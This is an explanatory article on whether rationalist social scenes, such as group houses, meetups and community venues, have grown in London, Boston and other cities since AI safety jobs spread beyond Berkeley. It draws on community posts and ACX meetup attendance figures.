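# Rationalist social life outside Berkeley since AI safety jobs spread to other cities

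## The Berkeley community and the newer AI safety hubs

The rationalist community is a loose social movement that grew up around LessWrong, a forum for essays about reasoning that the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Rationalists try to hold accurate beliefs and act sensibly on them, and many think advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing this and lesser AI disasters.

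For years, people who wanted to live among rationalists and work on AI safety tended to move to Berkeley, California. From about 2022, London, Boston and several other cities gained AI safety offices or training programmes, and Britain set up a government institute. It is much less clear that those cities also gained the social life people moved to Berkeley for, such as housemates, dinners, a choir and friends within walking distance.

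### Two movements and one field

Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* traces the community to the mid-2000s, when readers gathered around Yudkowsky's long essay series, the "Sequences", and later around a Harry Potter fan novel with a scientifically minded hero. AI was always one of the community's main interests, and Yudkowsky also ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety nonprofit in Berkeley. According to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), he introduced the founders of the British AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, which helped them get started. The community therefore played a small part in London's AI industry more than a decade before the city had much of a safety field.

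Effective altruism (EA) is a neighbouring movement whose members try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. It has its own local groups, conferences and surveys, and many of its members care mainly about global poverty or animals and have never read LessWrong. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* describes much more overlap with the rationalists in Berkeley than in any other EA community, and attributes this to the technical safety organisations there. An EA party in Berkeley will probably be full of rationalists, but a busy EA calendar in London or Boston is weak evidence of a rationalist scene.

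EA and the rationalist movement both brought people into AI safety. EA did most of the organized recruiting, through student groups, conferences and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The rationalists supplied the arguments, which anyone could read online, and ran some workshops. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 350 people about what had helped them into work on catastrophic risks such as AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, published some of the results. Respondents put 80,000 Hours among their top four influences about 125 times, university groups 90 times, EA conferences 70, Yudkowsky's writing 45 and the rest of LessWrong 40. The sample was not neutral, because Open Philanthropy invited people whose work it thought promising and who might have had important influences recently. Still, the order suggests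 that by 2023 a person could enter AI safety without much contact with rationalists.

Moving to the Bay Area was part of how the rationalist route worked. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit, ran workshops on clear thinking and then tried to assess the good they had done. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* cites CFAR's 2017 impact report, which found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's "expected impact". CFAR was assessing its own alumni, so the finding may reflect what CFAR valued as much as the effects of moving.

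### What Berkeley has

The "Bay Area" community mostly lives in a small part of the Bay Area. maia (2023), in *PSA*, reports more than one conversation with friends who wondered why so little rationalist activity happened in San Francisco. The answer was that San Francisco loses its rationalists to Berkeley and Oakland just as other cities do, only more so, because the move is easier. Forty-five minutes on a train turns out to matter a lot for socialising. Some members put up with awful commutes so that they can live near their friends. (A San Francisco resident objected in the comments that the city has enough rationalists and EAs to count as a community, and that the big AI companies are there. Nobody made much of a case for the South Bay.)

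Many of these people live in group houses, which they share partly because of Bay Area rents and partly because they belong to the same community. A typical house holds three to five people in their twenties or early thirties, who each have a bedroom and share the other rooms. In 2017, four such houses stood close together on Ward Street in Berkeley. Residents hoped to make a rationalist neighbourhood and were looking for tenants for four more rentals in the area, one with seven or eight bedrooms.

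Living in a group house also lets people meet without planning to. One commenter on *PSA*, who had lived in Berkeley, Oakland and San Francisco, called a group house the best way into the community. In downtown Oakland, the commenter could no longer walk to friends' homes and ran into fewer people on the street. In San Francisco, the commenter had a car but no rationalist housemates, and no longer really knew the new arrivals, though getting older and already having enough friends also contributed.

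Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape (2024) list regular public events in *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025*, including Thursday dinners at restaurants near the Berkeley campus, a Tuesday reading group on the Sequences, an occasional Sunday brunch at a Thai temple and a choir that rehearses every other week. They compiled the list because, in their words, the community "has an entry problem". Many of the groups on older lists no longer existed, and conversation had moved to private chat servers. People mostly find rooms in group houses through acquaintances. Most AI safety events aren't advertised, and the advice to visitors is to get to know people and ask.

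Once a year the community gathers for the Secular Solstice, a midwinter evening of songs and speeches that moves from light into darkness and back. On 6 December 2025 it filled a 490-seat theatre in Berkeley, with a live band and a choir of 28. Royster saw a guest list that included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and heard of friends travelling from Paris and Berlin. People from rival labs were singing in the same room, a clear sign that the job market and the social scene share the same people. The ritual began in New York, where Raymond Arnold, a web developer, held the first one in an apartment with 19 friends in 2011.

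Berkeley has an organisation whose staff run community spaces for a living, which other cities mostly lack. During 2022 and early 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure ran shared offices where a hundred or more people had more or less permanent access. It then renovated a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and in September 2023 began renting it out for events under the name Lighthaven. The campus has seven buildings, and the opening price was roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, though Lightcone charged less for projects it thought were good for the world. Only ten or twenty people live there permanently. The rest of the space is used for conferences and residential programmes, which according to LessWrong include MATS, a research training programme in AI safety.

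In 2025 more than 600 people came to LessOnline, Lighthaven's annual festival for bloggers and their readers, and 41 writers spent November at Lighthaven publishing a post a day. The campus then stayed open all December for solstice visitors, who could buy day passes, as *Solstice Season 2025* (2025) announced. When a reporter visited in July 2026 for Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 video makers were living there rent-free for a month. The reporter described the campus as the rationalists' default conference centre and clubhouse.

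Lightcone Infrastructure put Lighthaven's 2025 expenses at about $3.6 million, including $1 million of mortgage interest, against $3.2 million of revenue. Lightcone warned that it would probably close and start selling the campus if donors gave less than $1.4 million. The donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows about $1.46 million raised. Lighthaven stayed open, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact ran a residential course there from 31 August to 3 September 2026 (*Context Week*).

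Lighthaven's big weekends can also give a false idea of ordinary life in Berkeley. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, written by a Boston organiser in December 2025, describes a composite newcomer who falls in love with LessOnline, moves to Berkeley, and finds that half the people from that weekend live in Austin, Seattle or New York. Everyday life there doesn't include catered dinners, and friends are often busy. A fair comparison with another city has to use an ordinary weekday in Berkeley.

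Constellation, a shared building in Berkeley, hosts much of the local AI safety field, Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406*. It has roots in both movements. Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that many of Anthropic's founders and first employees came from the same community. But Constellation is a workplace, and another city could open a similar one without gaining any group houses.

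### When the work reached London and Boston

The main dates are these:

- 2010, London: DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought and that now employs safety researchers, gets its start.
- 2019, Britain: 80,000 Hours moves there from the Bay Area.
- Late 2022, Boston: the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) forms to support safety research and student groups at Harvard and MIT.
- September 2023, London: the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opens a shared office for safety researchers and small organisations.
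- November 2023, London: the British government launches its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

London got employers, and LISA's founders (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues) described it as the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major AI labs. They also pointed to local researchers who wanted to do safety work but would not or could not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. In Boston, CBAI began with students, running a winter machine learning course and helping the university groups. It had few paid posts of its own, so if jobs do create social scenes, London was more likely than Boston to develop one.

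### Four signs of a social scene

A count of safety researchers won't settle whether a city has a social scene in the Berkeley sense. Four indicators come closer:

1. regular meetups;
2. group houses;
3. a venue with paid or steady organisers;
4. informal invitations that a newcomer can get.

Regularity matters more than size for the meetups. Twice a year ACX advertises local gatherings of its readers all over the world, but a city can take part without holding any events in between. A member of the Portland group, commenting on *PSA*, said it had about twenty regulars and thought that two hundred would add little, except for people looking for a partner or professional contacts. That seems right for friendship, though an activity such as a choir may need a larger group.

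Whether group houses welcome visitors matters more than how many there are. A house that hosts a dinner every Friday helps a newcomer far more than three flats of colleagues who keep to themselves.

To pass the venue test, a community needs a place it can count on, which need not be a 30,000-square-foot campus, and someone who keeps it running, whether for a salary or out of long habit. A safety office passes only if people who don't work in safety can come in. LISA offers its residents regular socials, but these are little evidence of whether anyone else can come.

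Invitations are the hardest to check from outside because they leave no public record, so the evidence has to come from people's own accounts. Accounts from Berkeley are mixed. In the replies to *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, one person who had moved from New York was thriving, with friends to see in nearly every hour outside work, but had heard of others who took years to find good company because they had not arrived through a professional programme. Another resident warned that community can be harder to find in Berkeley because it is so professionalised and has so many competing events. It might therefore be easier to get invited to a party in another city, even one with far fewer parties.

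The later sections apply these four indicators to London, Boston and other cities.

### Three possible answers

One possibility is that the social scenes in newer hubs grew with the jobs, as in Berkeley. *PSA* notes that a surprising share of the community works at rationalist or closely related nonprofits, most of them in the East Bay. These jobs give people a reason to stay, and the community makes the jobs more attractive. A new office in London or Boston also brings together people of similar age and interests who need somewhere to live, so some of them have probably rented houses together or started reading groups.

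The opposite answer is that AI safety jobs spread to other cities without bringing rationalist social scenes with them. The field now hires civil servants, academics and engineers, many of whom came in through a course or a careers adviser and have no interest in LessWrong meetups. Open Philanthropy's survey is some evidence for this. These people may have a good social life at the office or with old friends, but it isn't a rationalist one, and more hiring won't create a rationalist scene unless somebody organises it. On this view, Berkeley was a special case because its safety organisations grew out of a community that was already living together.

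The scenes outside Berkeley may predate the AI safety jobs. LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities* dates the New York group to 2009 and calls it the oldest local chapter. The New York Times mentions early group houses in New York and Boston, and meetings in Britain. The Boston organiser moved there in November 2019 to be near rationalist friends, about three years before CBAI existed. If this is the general pattern, a lively scene in Boston today is no evidence that safety jobs produce scenes, and a count of current meetups can't distinguish scenes the jobs produced from those that already existed.

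Dates can help show whether safety jobs created a city's rationalist social life. If they did, group houses and weekly meetups should multiply after 2022 in Boston and after 2023 in London, with safety staff among the hosts. If the jobs came without a social scene, the offices should fill while meetups stay at about their earlier level. If the scene is older than the jobs, there should be records of it from before those dates, run by people with other occupations. More than one of these can be true of the same city, since a group that programmers founded in 2012 could still have gained its best organiser from a safety office in 2024, or lost that organiser to Berkeley.

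## Arguments over whether jobs build or drain a local community

Rationalists were already arguing about losing organisers in 2017, when London and Boston had few safety jobs. In *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer living in New York, complained that many of the community's best people were moving to Berkeley, "hollowing out and devastating their local communities". He thought they felt comfortable doing this because they believed local groups existed to supply Berkeley with people. When they weren't careful, they said "the rationalist community" to mean the rationalists in Berkeley.

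Mowshowitz also thought the move was bad for the people who made it. He borrowed an idea from the start-up investor Paul Graham, that each city encourages a particular ambition in its residents. Graham's impression was that people in Berkeley want to live well, and Mowshowitz feared that rationalists who had come to save the world were now mostly improving their own lives. His view was second-hand, drawn largely from an essay by Sarah Constantin, who lived in Berkeley and liked it. Raymond Arnold, who had held the first Solstice in New York, had a different impression. He was driving across the country to join the Berkeley community because on every visit he had found people who treated saving the world as a normal thing to attempt.

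### New York and Vancouver

The longest reply, *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), came from an organiser in Vancouver. It argues that a local group can survive losing its leaders if it trains new ones as fast as the old ones leave. The organiser believed that Berkeley's recruiters were taking leaders faster than most groups were training replacements, and that Berkeley would eventually suffer too, since its newcomers came from those groups.

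The worst account came from New York. Mowshowitz wrote in the replies that most of the high-level rationalists who started there now lived in Berkeley, and that their departure made the New York community "outright collapse" for years. It recovered, then lost two more vital members and almost lost its only group space with them. By 2018 he had stopped working on the community because he couldn't see how to keep the results from being "raided". Friends were still trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before he wrote. If others reasoned as he did, the prospect of losing members discouraged people from building local communities even before anyone left.

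In Vancouver hardly anyone left, mainly because Canadians find it hard to get permanent residence in the United States. A couple of members spent several months of 2013 in the Bay Area and came home with wonderful stories. They persuaded others to attend workshops run by CFAR, the rationality-training nonprofit, and those members returned with the same stories. The group then sank into a malaise, discouraged because its members agreed that nothing comparable was possible in Vancouver. Many drifted towards local EA organisations.

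The comparison that discouraged them may also have been wrong. One commenter replied that people in Berkeley have the same slump after CFAR workshops, and that the thriving community the visitors imagined existed only at the workshops. The Vancouver organiser mostly agreed. Newcomers later made the same mistake about Lighthaven's festivals.

The organiser of Vancouver's rationalist community credits its revival to two polls and to housing posts, and mentions no new employer. The polls, run in the local Facebook group, asked when people were free and what they wanted to do. Matching the answers produced several small gatherings at once, which other members hosted. A pinned post about rooms and housemates helped people set up shared homes. The scale was small, with the number of rationalist houses rising from one to three in eight months, or from two to four in six months (the organiser gives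 both figures in the same discussion).

Some of the other histories in the post are less reliable. It says a Seattle reading group lapsed for more than a year after members left for Berkeley. The group's founder replied that, as far as they knew, it had kept meeting weekly without a significant break, and that the city had gained several group houses. People had left Seattle, but the post, written by an outsider, overstated the harm.

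### Who gains when someone moves

One of the more active rationalists in New York, who was hosting the meetup at home, argued that a heavily invested rationalist would be personally better off in Berkeley. Many rationalists there lived on the same streets as their friends, and some were likely to start raising and teaching children together. The same person was unsure whether all this moving was good for the community in the long run. Each move can be sensible for the person who makes it while leaving those who stay with a weaker community. A former Berkeley resident disputed even the personal benefit, having spent a few years there at great expense without ever feeling part of the community.

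Another commenter disliked the word "raiding" because the people who move have chosen to. A technical AI researcher in Japan, for example, would probably achieve more by joining an existing team, most likely in the Bay Area, than by founding one at home. But the commenter suspected that the gains shrink as more people arrive. Few rationalists are AI researchers, and the best-connected people in Berkeley have limited free time, so a typical rationalist considering the move might do better to stay and build up a smaller hub.

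A second New York organiser answered Mowshowitz optimistically. The organiser had returned from a CFAR mentors' workshop in March 2018 wanting to improve the ordinary Tuesday meetup. Within months the group had met several new people, found a second venue in a penthouse and hosted a famous writer. Investing in a local group "pays off fast", the organiser wrote, because it improves next Tuesday's meetup as well as building friendships that last for decades. Over decades people move in and out of every city anyway, and the organiser's wife and several close friends had come to New York from the Bay Area.

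The two New Yorkers were describing the same city in the same year, but Mowshowitz wanted a community he could count on for the long term, while the Tuesday organiser wanted a good evening. The organiser seems to be right about meetups. Mowshowitz's worry still applies to group houses and shared schools, which need some of the same people to be there five years later.

One commenter suggested that rationalist groups should specialise, as university departments do, so New York might have kept people by offering something Berkeley lacked. The Kernel Project in Manchester, launched with the post *The Craft and the Community*, had tried something similar. Mowshowitz liked the idea but feared failure. He pointed to MetaMed, a medical research start-up that had, in effect, given some rationalists a reason to be in New York. When it failed, the city lost several of its key members. An employer can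 apparently hold part of a local scene together, but the scene then depends partly on how well the employer does.

### The village and the mission

Arnold had settled in Berkeley by the time he wrote *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (2019). He remembered a friend saying that in New York they had gone to "rationality club" once a week, while in Berkeley they lived in a small village and met people they knew on the way to the grocery store. Arnold used "the village" to mean a home among like-minded people, which helps its members make friends, raise children and get through bad times. The mission is the effort to secure a good future for humanity. In Berkeley it centres on existential risk, which covers threats such as advanced AI that could wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects.

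Arnold observed that over about ten years the mission had acquired serious organisations, while hardly anyone had built institutions for the village. He thought this was because both need the same rare people, who can see what needs doing and do it. People who can run a village can usually also work on the mission, and most of the ablest organisers soon join a mission organisation. Arnold ranked the mission above the village and didn't want to stop them. He asked only that mission workers contribute some "taxes" by helping at events, giving money or occasionally throwing a party.

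Unlike the drain Mowshowitz described, this one doesn't require anyone to leave town. For example, someone who hosts dinners in Berkeley might take a job at a safety nonprofit there and stop hosting. A commenter on the Vancouver post had noticed a similar problem, saying that the people working on existential risk also recruited from within Berkeley, with some debilitating effects on the rest of the community. London and Boston could have the same problem even if nobody there moved to California. A local safety office gives an organiser a reason to stay in the city, but the job is demanding and can leave less time for organising.

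People had gathered in Berkeley because of the mission, and Arnold thought the village still got its energy, shared story and much of its money from it, so he did not conclude that the village would do better without it. He had watched several attempts at atheist congregations fail, in his view because they offered nothing special and their members had little in common. One reader doubted that a shared story matters so much, and argued that stable villages historically had several industries, whereas rationalists depended on tech jobs and the mission.

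Constantin had made a sharper separation two years earlier in *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017), the essay Mowshowitz was answering. She valued Berkeley as a haven for people who don't fit in elsewhere, and a haven has to take its members in even when they are struggling. A project with goals in the outside world can't promise unconditional support, because it has to be able to reject people who aren't good enough. She counted AI research as such a project, along with attempts to improve human reasoning, which many rationalists regarded as the whole point of having a community.

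Constantin thought AI research and the social community would each do better separately, though she still expected friendships between people in the two. She argued that AI research gains nothing by hiring mainly from one circle of friends, and that having AI researchers as members doesn't make a circle of friends better at babysitting or settling quarrels between housemates. She was also sceptical that good social cohesion in Berkeley made anyone more rational. She had first written that community members did no better than other educated people on tests of cognitive bias, but corrected this because respondents to a 2012 LessWrong survey had done better than the participants in the original studies. Mowshowitz objected that the point of bringing such people together was for them to think and work better than they could apart.

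If Constantin was right, a city hasn't failed just because its AI safety staff come from anywhere and its rationalists meet separately for dinner. But Arnold would expect the dinners to lose their energy eventually.

Neither view settles who will pay for local community life. In 2018 the founder of REACH, a rationalist community centre in Berkeley, applied for a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which turned the proposal down because more established groups with clearer results had applied in the same round. The founder bore the financial risk personally. Arnold thought Berkeley could use one or two more places like REACH, and wanted organisers who would commit for at least two years.

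CEA did pay people to organise local EA groups, but it advertised the work partly as preparation for other jobs. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* (2022), the Vancouver organiser quotes CEA's statement on its grants page that many former grantees had moved on to other organisations in the movement. This makes Arnold's problem part of the job, because a good local organiser is expected to leave.

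### Trying to leave the Bay Area

The pandemic let Berkeley's rationalists test how much they needed to live there. By September 2020, most of the rationalist houses that mingyuan, a MIRI employee, knew of had moved or dissolved. In *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), mingyuan asked where everyone might go. Popular suggestions over the years had included New York, Oxford, Prague, a castle, and the suggester's own place of origin.

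One commenter thought the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways but saw strong reasons to stay, because employers can persuade top programmers to move there more easily than to Blackpool or Phoenix, and because occasional LessWrong readers who might get more involved are more likely to live there than in any other possible hub. For those who did want to leave, the commenter suggested copying the Free State Project, in which 20,000 libertarians signed up to move to one American state and chose New Hampshire, but said they were too attached to a group house to take part themselves.

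In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), published after six weeks of discussion, mingyuan estimated that the rationalist community in Berkeley and San Francisco had at least 400 people before the pandemic. Berkeley had about 30 rationalist group houses and San Francisco had 8. Assuming that each house held five people and that half the community lived in such houses, the total was 380, which mingyuan rounded up. The estimate was probably too low, since the 2019 winter solstice had sold nearly 300 tickets.

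MIRI was then considering a move to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could name only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. The obstacles were mostly ordinary needs, such as jobs, people to date and a nearby airport. People also need what mingyuan called lines of retreat. Someone who leaves a rationalist nonprofit in the Bay Area can find another job and keep the same friends, but in a small town with one rationalist employer, quitting would mean losing both. On this view, a local scene depends on a large surrounding job market more than on a few safety jobs.

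mingyuan advised people to stay in the Bay Area, or to choose Boston if they left California and Oxford if they left the United States, and wanted smaller hubs such as Prague to get more attention. In a footnote, mingyuan conceded that local groups might be stronger without the "Berkeley brain drain". A former MIRI employee agreed in the comments and described a tension that still matters. Putting every organisation in one place helps them get work done, but having a healthy group near every major university helps with recruitment.

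MIRI kept looking for a new location, and Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, reported that it had spent hundreds of hours on the search and narrowed it to 30 promising parts of the United States. It wanted a quiet campus near nature but within driving distance of a city. The favourites were Bellingham, between Seattle and Vancouver, and Peekskill, on the Hudson River north of New York, where MIRI could imagine a chain of rationalist communities along the railway line. Readers warned that both places were too far from a big city for MIRI to hire well. They worried especially about people with working partners, because each couple would need two jobs in the same small town.

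On 28 June 2021 the board member Blake Borgeson announced that MIRI would not relocate, mainly because it was unsure of its research strategy and reluctant to pay for a move based on guesses about what it would need in two to five years. Bellingham had also come to seem too isolated and too dark in winter, and the Peekskill area has a lot of Lyme disease. The social scene therefore did not decide the matter. The list of five potential followers was one household's guess, and since MIRI stayed, nobody had to choose whether to follow it.

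*reflections on lockdown, two years out* (2023), by a rationalist who stayed in Berkeley, says that three quarters of the city's pre-pandemic group houses closed in 2020 and never reopened. REACH closed too. Everyone who worked at MIRI left Berkeley, and probably fewer than a quarter of the city's rationalists remained. The author thinks the community died and that those who stayed, mostly the LessWrong team, deliberately built a new one with almost entirely different locations, institutions and central figures.

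The old scene unsurprisingly collapsed when people couldn't meet indoors. The rebuilding is more informative, since according to this account it happened only because particular people decided to stay and do it. But the organisers on the LessWrong team were also paid to work on a rationalist project, and those jobs kept them in Berkeley, so volunteers alone can't explain the rebuilding.

By 2022 the argument had become less heated. An EA Forum post, *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* (2022), reopened the question of location for effective altruists. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* the Vancouver organiser, who had not run a rationality group for some years, withdrew much of the 2018 post. There seemed to be less resentment of the Bay Area, partly because AI now seemed so urgent, and EA was now sending more people there than the rationalist groups were. The organiser still worried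 that groups might lose leaders faster than they could replace them. A commenter in Philadelphia had begun to doubt that losing them mattered, because the few ambitious people there didn't seem to do much for everyone else at the meetups.

### Three predictions

These arguments lead to different expectations about London, Boston and the other cities that gained safety jobs.

Arnold's explanation of Berkeley is roughly that jobs attract friends, and a scene follows. If the same holds elsewhere, new group houses and meetups should follow the offices, and people with other occupations should later move to the city to be near the safety staff. The scene should also suffer if a big local employer closes, as New York's did after MetaMed closed.

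If jobs absorb organisers and thin the local scene, meetups should lapse or change hands soon after their hosts start safety jobs, whether in Berkeley or across town. Headcounts could easily fail to show this. In the 2018 discussion, one commenter pointed out that community surveys count everybody above a low level of involvement equally. A city that lost its five best organisers would look almost unchanged.

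*A scene depends on dedicated organisers and is largely independent of jobs.* If so, meetups and group houses should come and go with one or two committed people, whether or not a city has safety employers. Vancouver's revival and New York's improved Tuesdays fit this, though in both cases the evidence comes from the organiser who did the work.

Cities with no safety employers are the most useful test of whether jobs create scenes, because a lively scene there must have another cause. In cities with safety jobs, the histories of individual organisers will be more useful than totals. The relevant facts are who ran the meetup before the office opened, what that person did next, and whether anyone took over. Paid organisers are harder to interpret. If a safety funder pays someone to run a community space, the scene depends on both the organiser and safety money, and only losing one of them would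 show which it needed more.

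## What meetup counts and surveys show

Attendance figures from before 2022 are patchy but useful, because an office can't have attracted people who were already meeting before it opened. Most of the figures come from Meetups Everywhere, the gatherings that Scott Alexander advertises on his blog. Volunteers run the meetups, and some report afterwards how many people came.

### Crowds before the safety offices

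In the first round, in spring 2017, readers met in 65 cities. The organisers of 43 meetups sent in details, and *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* gives an average attendance of 16.7 and a maximum of about 50. The true average was probably lower, since organisers had less reason to report meetups that flopped.

The autumn 2019 round was much bigger. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* puts total attendance at 1,476. Organisers planned 111 meetups and confirmed that 81 took place. About fifty of these drew ten people or fewer, while Boston had 140, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, together about a quarter of the total.

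Two years later, volunteers arranged outdoor meetups in 170 cities. The organisers' attendance sheet for 2021 gives round numbers, presumably estimates: 180 people for Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, 150 each for London and Berkeley, 130 for Berlin, 100 for Austin and 50 for Cambridge, England.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) formed about a year after that, and LISA, London's shared safety office, opened about two years after. London already had DeepMind and 80,000 Hours in 2021, so some people there already worked on AI or worried about it. But LISA and the government's institute can't explain the crowd of 150, which gathered before either existed. The gap is longer in Boston, which topped the list in 2019, three years before CBAI formed. Both cities had large readerships before most of the new jobs arrived.

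The meetups' current coordinator, known as Skyler, wondered in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten why Boston's numbers came so close to those of New York, which has about twelve times the population. One reader pointed to Boston's universities. Another thought it was fairer to compare the metropolitan areas, with roughly 8 million people around Boston and 23 million around New York, since people will travel a long way for something that happens twice a year. In its advice to volunteers, Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) says the biggest meetups have been in large American cities, especially those with universities or technology companies, which fits the first explanation.

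Universities also train AI researchers, so a city could have a crowded meetup and a safety office because of its universities, without either having led to the other. The fact that Boston has both, for example, doesn't show that the jobs built the scene, and even perfect attendance records wouldn't settle the question.

### The effect of Scott Alexander's visits

The headline figures are also inflated because people came to meet Scott Alexander. In 2019 he toured the United States and went to as many meetups as he could. Meetups on his route drew 6.1 times their usual attendance, while the others drew 1.6 times. In 2021 he concentrated on Europe, with a few American stops. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) listed Berkeley, Boston, Berlin, London, and Cambridge, England, on his provisional itinerary.

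If Alexander's visit raised attendance in London by the same factor as on his American tour, the usual London meetup at the time had about 150 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 25 people, a healthy but small local group. The table uses the same calculation for other cities, dividing by 1.6 where he did not plan a visit.

| City | Attendance in 2021 | On Alexander's itinerary? | Implied usual attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
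| Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts | 180 | Yes | 30 |
| London | 150 | Yes | 25 |
| Berkeley | 150 | Yes | 25 |
| Berlin | 130 | Yes | 21 |
| Austin | 100 | No | 63 |
| Cambridge, England | 50 | Yes | 8 |
| Chicago | 40 | No | 25 |
| Amsterdam | 29 | No | 18 |

Some of these results are hard to believe. Berkeley comes out level with Chicago, although mingyuan had estimated at least 400 rationalists in Berkeley and San Francisco before the pandemic. Alexander's local meetup is the Berkeley one, so his presence probably raised attendance less there than in Berlin, and dividing by 6.1 overcorrects. People who already have a choir and dinners to go to may also skip a meetup aimed at strangers. Austin comes out at twice the size of Boston. It may have had an unusually strong group, or something else may have raised attendance that year.

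The multiplier is unreliable. Many organisers had only a vague idea of their usual attendance, and many cities had no usual meetup at all. Small groups can also raise the average, because a group that goes from 5 people to 40 has grown eightfold, while one that goes from 50 to 100 has only doubled. London's usual meetup had 50 people if its true multiplier was 3, but 15 if it was 10. Usual attendance also isn't the same as the number of regulars. If 25 people come each time and each of them comes to every other meetup, the group has 50 members.

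By this rough method, an advertised Berlin meetup without Alexander should draw about 21 × 1.6 ≈ 34 people. Milli (2026), in *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, expected 25 to 50 there, as in previous years. So the method works fairly well in one city, at least if Berlin's readership hasn't changed much since 2021. By the same method, an advertised London meetup without Alexander would have drawn about 40 people in 2021.

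Alexander could fill a park in London or Berlin because many of his readers already lived nearby, even if most of them never went to an ordinary meetup. Lisbon and Madrid were on the same itinerary and had only 21 and 19 people.

### What happened after 2022

Determining whether the new jobs enlarged the meetups would require yearly attendance counts for each city since 2021, but there seems to be no public list of these for 2022 to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's spring 2026 call for volunteers directed them to a sheet of attendance "last time", but Skyler was still relying on old figures. When a reader in Bloomington, Indiana, wrote on the blog that nobody had come to a meetup there a couple of years earlier, Skyler replied that somebody had reported six people in 2021 and that attendance "ebbs and flows".

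More data may exist. In the earlier discussion of Boston and New York, one reader quoted three figures for Chicago (90, 40 and 50) and three for Philadelphia (70, 30 and 17), without giving the years. If the Philadelphia numbers are right, a city's turnout can vary fourfold between rounds, so a single later count for London or Boston would be weak evidence of how turnout there has changed.

The number of cities taking part rose from 170 in 2021 to 205 in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), then fell to somewhat over 180 in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) again lists over 180, as does Skyler's autumn 2026 announcement. AI safety grew a great deal over those years, while the number of cities stayed about the same. But London and Boston were already listed, and each city counts once whether 150 people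 come or only the organiser does, so the listings can't show growth within a city.

There are a few hints about London. Edward Saperia, who organises the twice-yearly meetup there, described it in *Astral Codex Ten London Meetup* as the largest outside San Francisco and warned that people without tickets might not get in. In 2021, Boston's meetup was larger. A reader commenting on the spring 2026 call found the London meetup well organised "but a bit busy and overwhelming" and offered to start a smaller one in south London.

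Skyler also reported often listing only one of the meetups within 30 to 60 minutes of each other in the advertised rounds, so that everybody goes to one big gathering. A high count may therefore come from a city with one group or with several that combined for the day, which could easily mislead someone comparing London with the Bay Area, where people have held separate meetups outside Berkeley. In 2021, for example, seven people met in Belmont, south of San Francisco, and the Berkeley figure leaves them out.

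Skyler recommends the autumn round to anyone who will go to only one meetup a year, which is another reason not to treat its attendance as typical. The announcements also help the coordinator check which groups are still active. Some groups began with one of these events, including a few where a traveller volunteered to host in a city where they didn't live and local people kept the meetup going.

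For autumn 2026, Alexander provisionally planned to attend only the San Francisco meetup. If the organisers ever publish that round's attendance, the figures for London and Boston will not be affected by a visit from him. Organisers can also add notes to the announcement about who is hosting. In Brisbane, the local ACX readers, EA group and AI safety group hosted the meetup together. Notes like that show AI safety people helping to run a rationalist event, which higher attendance alone would not show.

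### Large meetups and close communities

On his 2019 tour, Alexander saw many local groups within a few weeks, which hardly anyone else had done. He found many of the meetups enjoyable but rather superficial. People talked about their jobs and favourite posts, then went home. He thought group houses distinguished some cities from others, and wrote that the difference in the level of community was "pretty stark" even between cities that both had good meetup groups. In some places he heard people mourn the loss of their main group house and the things it had let them do.

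He singled out the communities in the Bay Area and Seattle as really great. He didn't include Boston or New York, which had the largest and second-largest crowds, so his ranking by closeness didn't match his ranking by size. His impressions came from short, exhausting visits, and he had known the Bay Area far longer than anywhere else. But he is the only person known to have compared so many of these groups first-hand.

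A large meetup can still enlarge a group if the newcomers come back. At the 40 meetups in 2019 with usable data, the number of new people who joined a mailing list averaged 77% of the group's usual attendance. The average was 170% on the tour and 58% elsewhere. Alexander thought this implausibly large and didn't know how many would return. The 2017 round suggests that few did. Only two established groups from that round reported on their next meeting, and at most 17% of the newcomers came. At that rate, the 125 or so extra people in London in 2021 would have added about 20 to the next meetup, and presumably fewer to later ones.

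One reader had seen a group grow by a different method. It went from one meetup a week to two, one for discussion and one for eating out, and attendance and the sense of community both rose quickly. Another reader thought twice a week was a lot to ask, since nearly every club they had belonged to met weekly. Both methods require someone willing to host more often, but not a larger readership.

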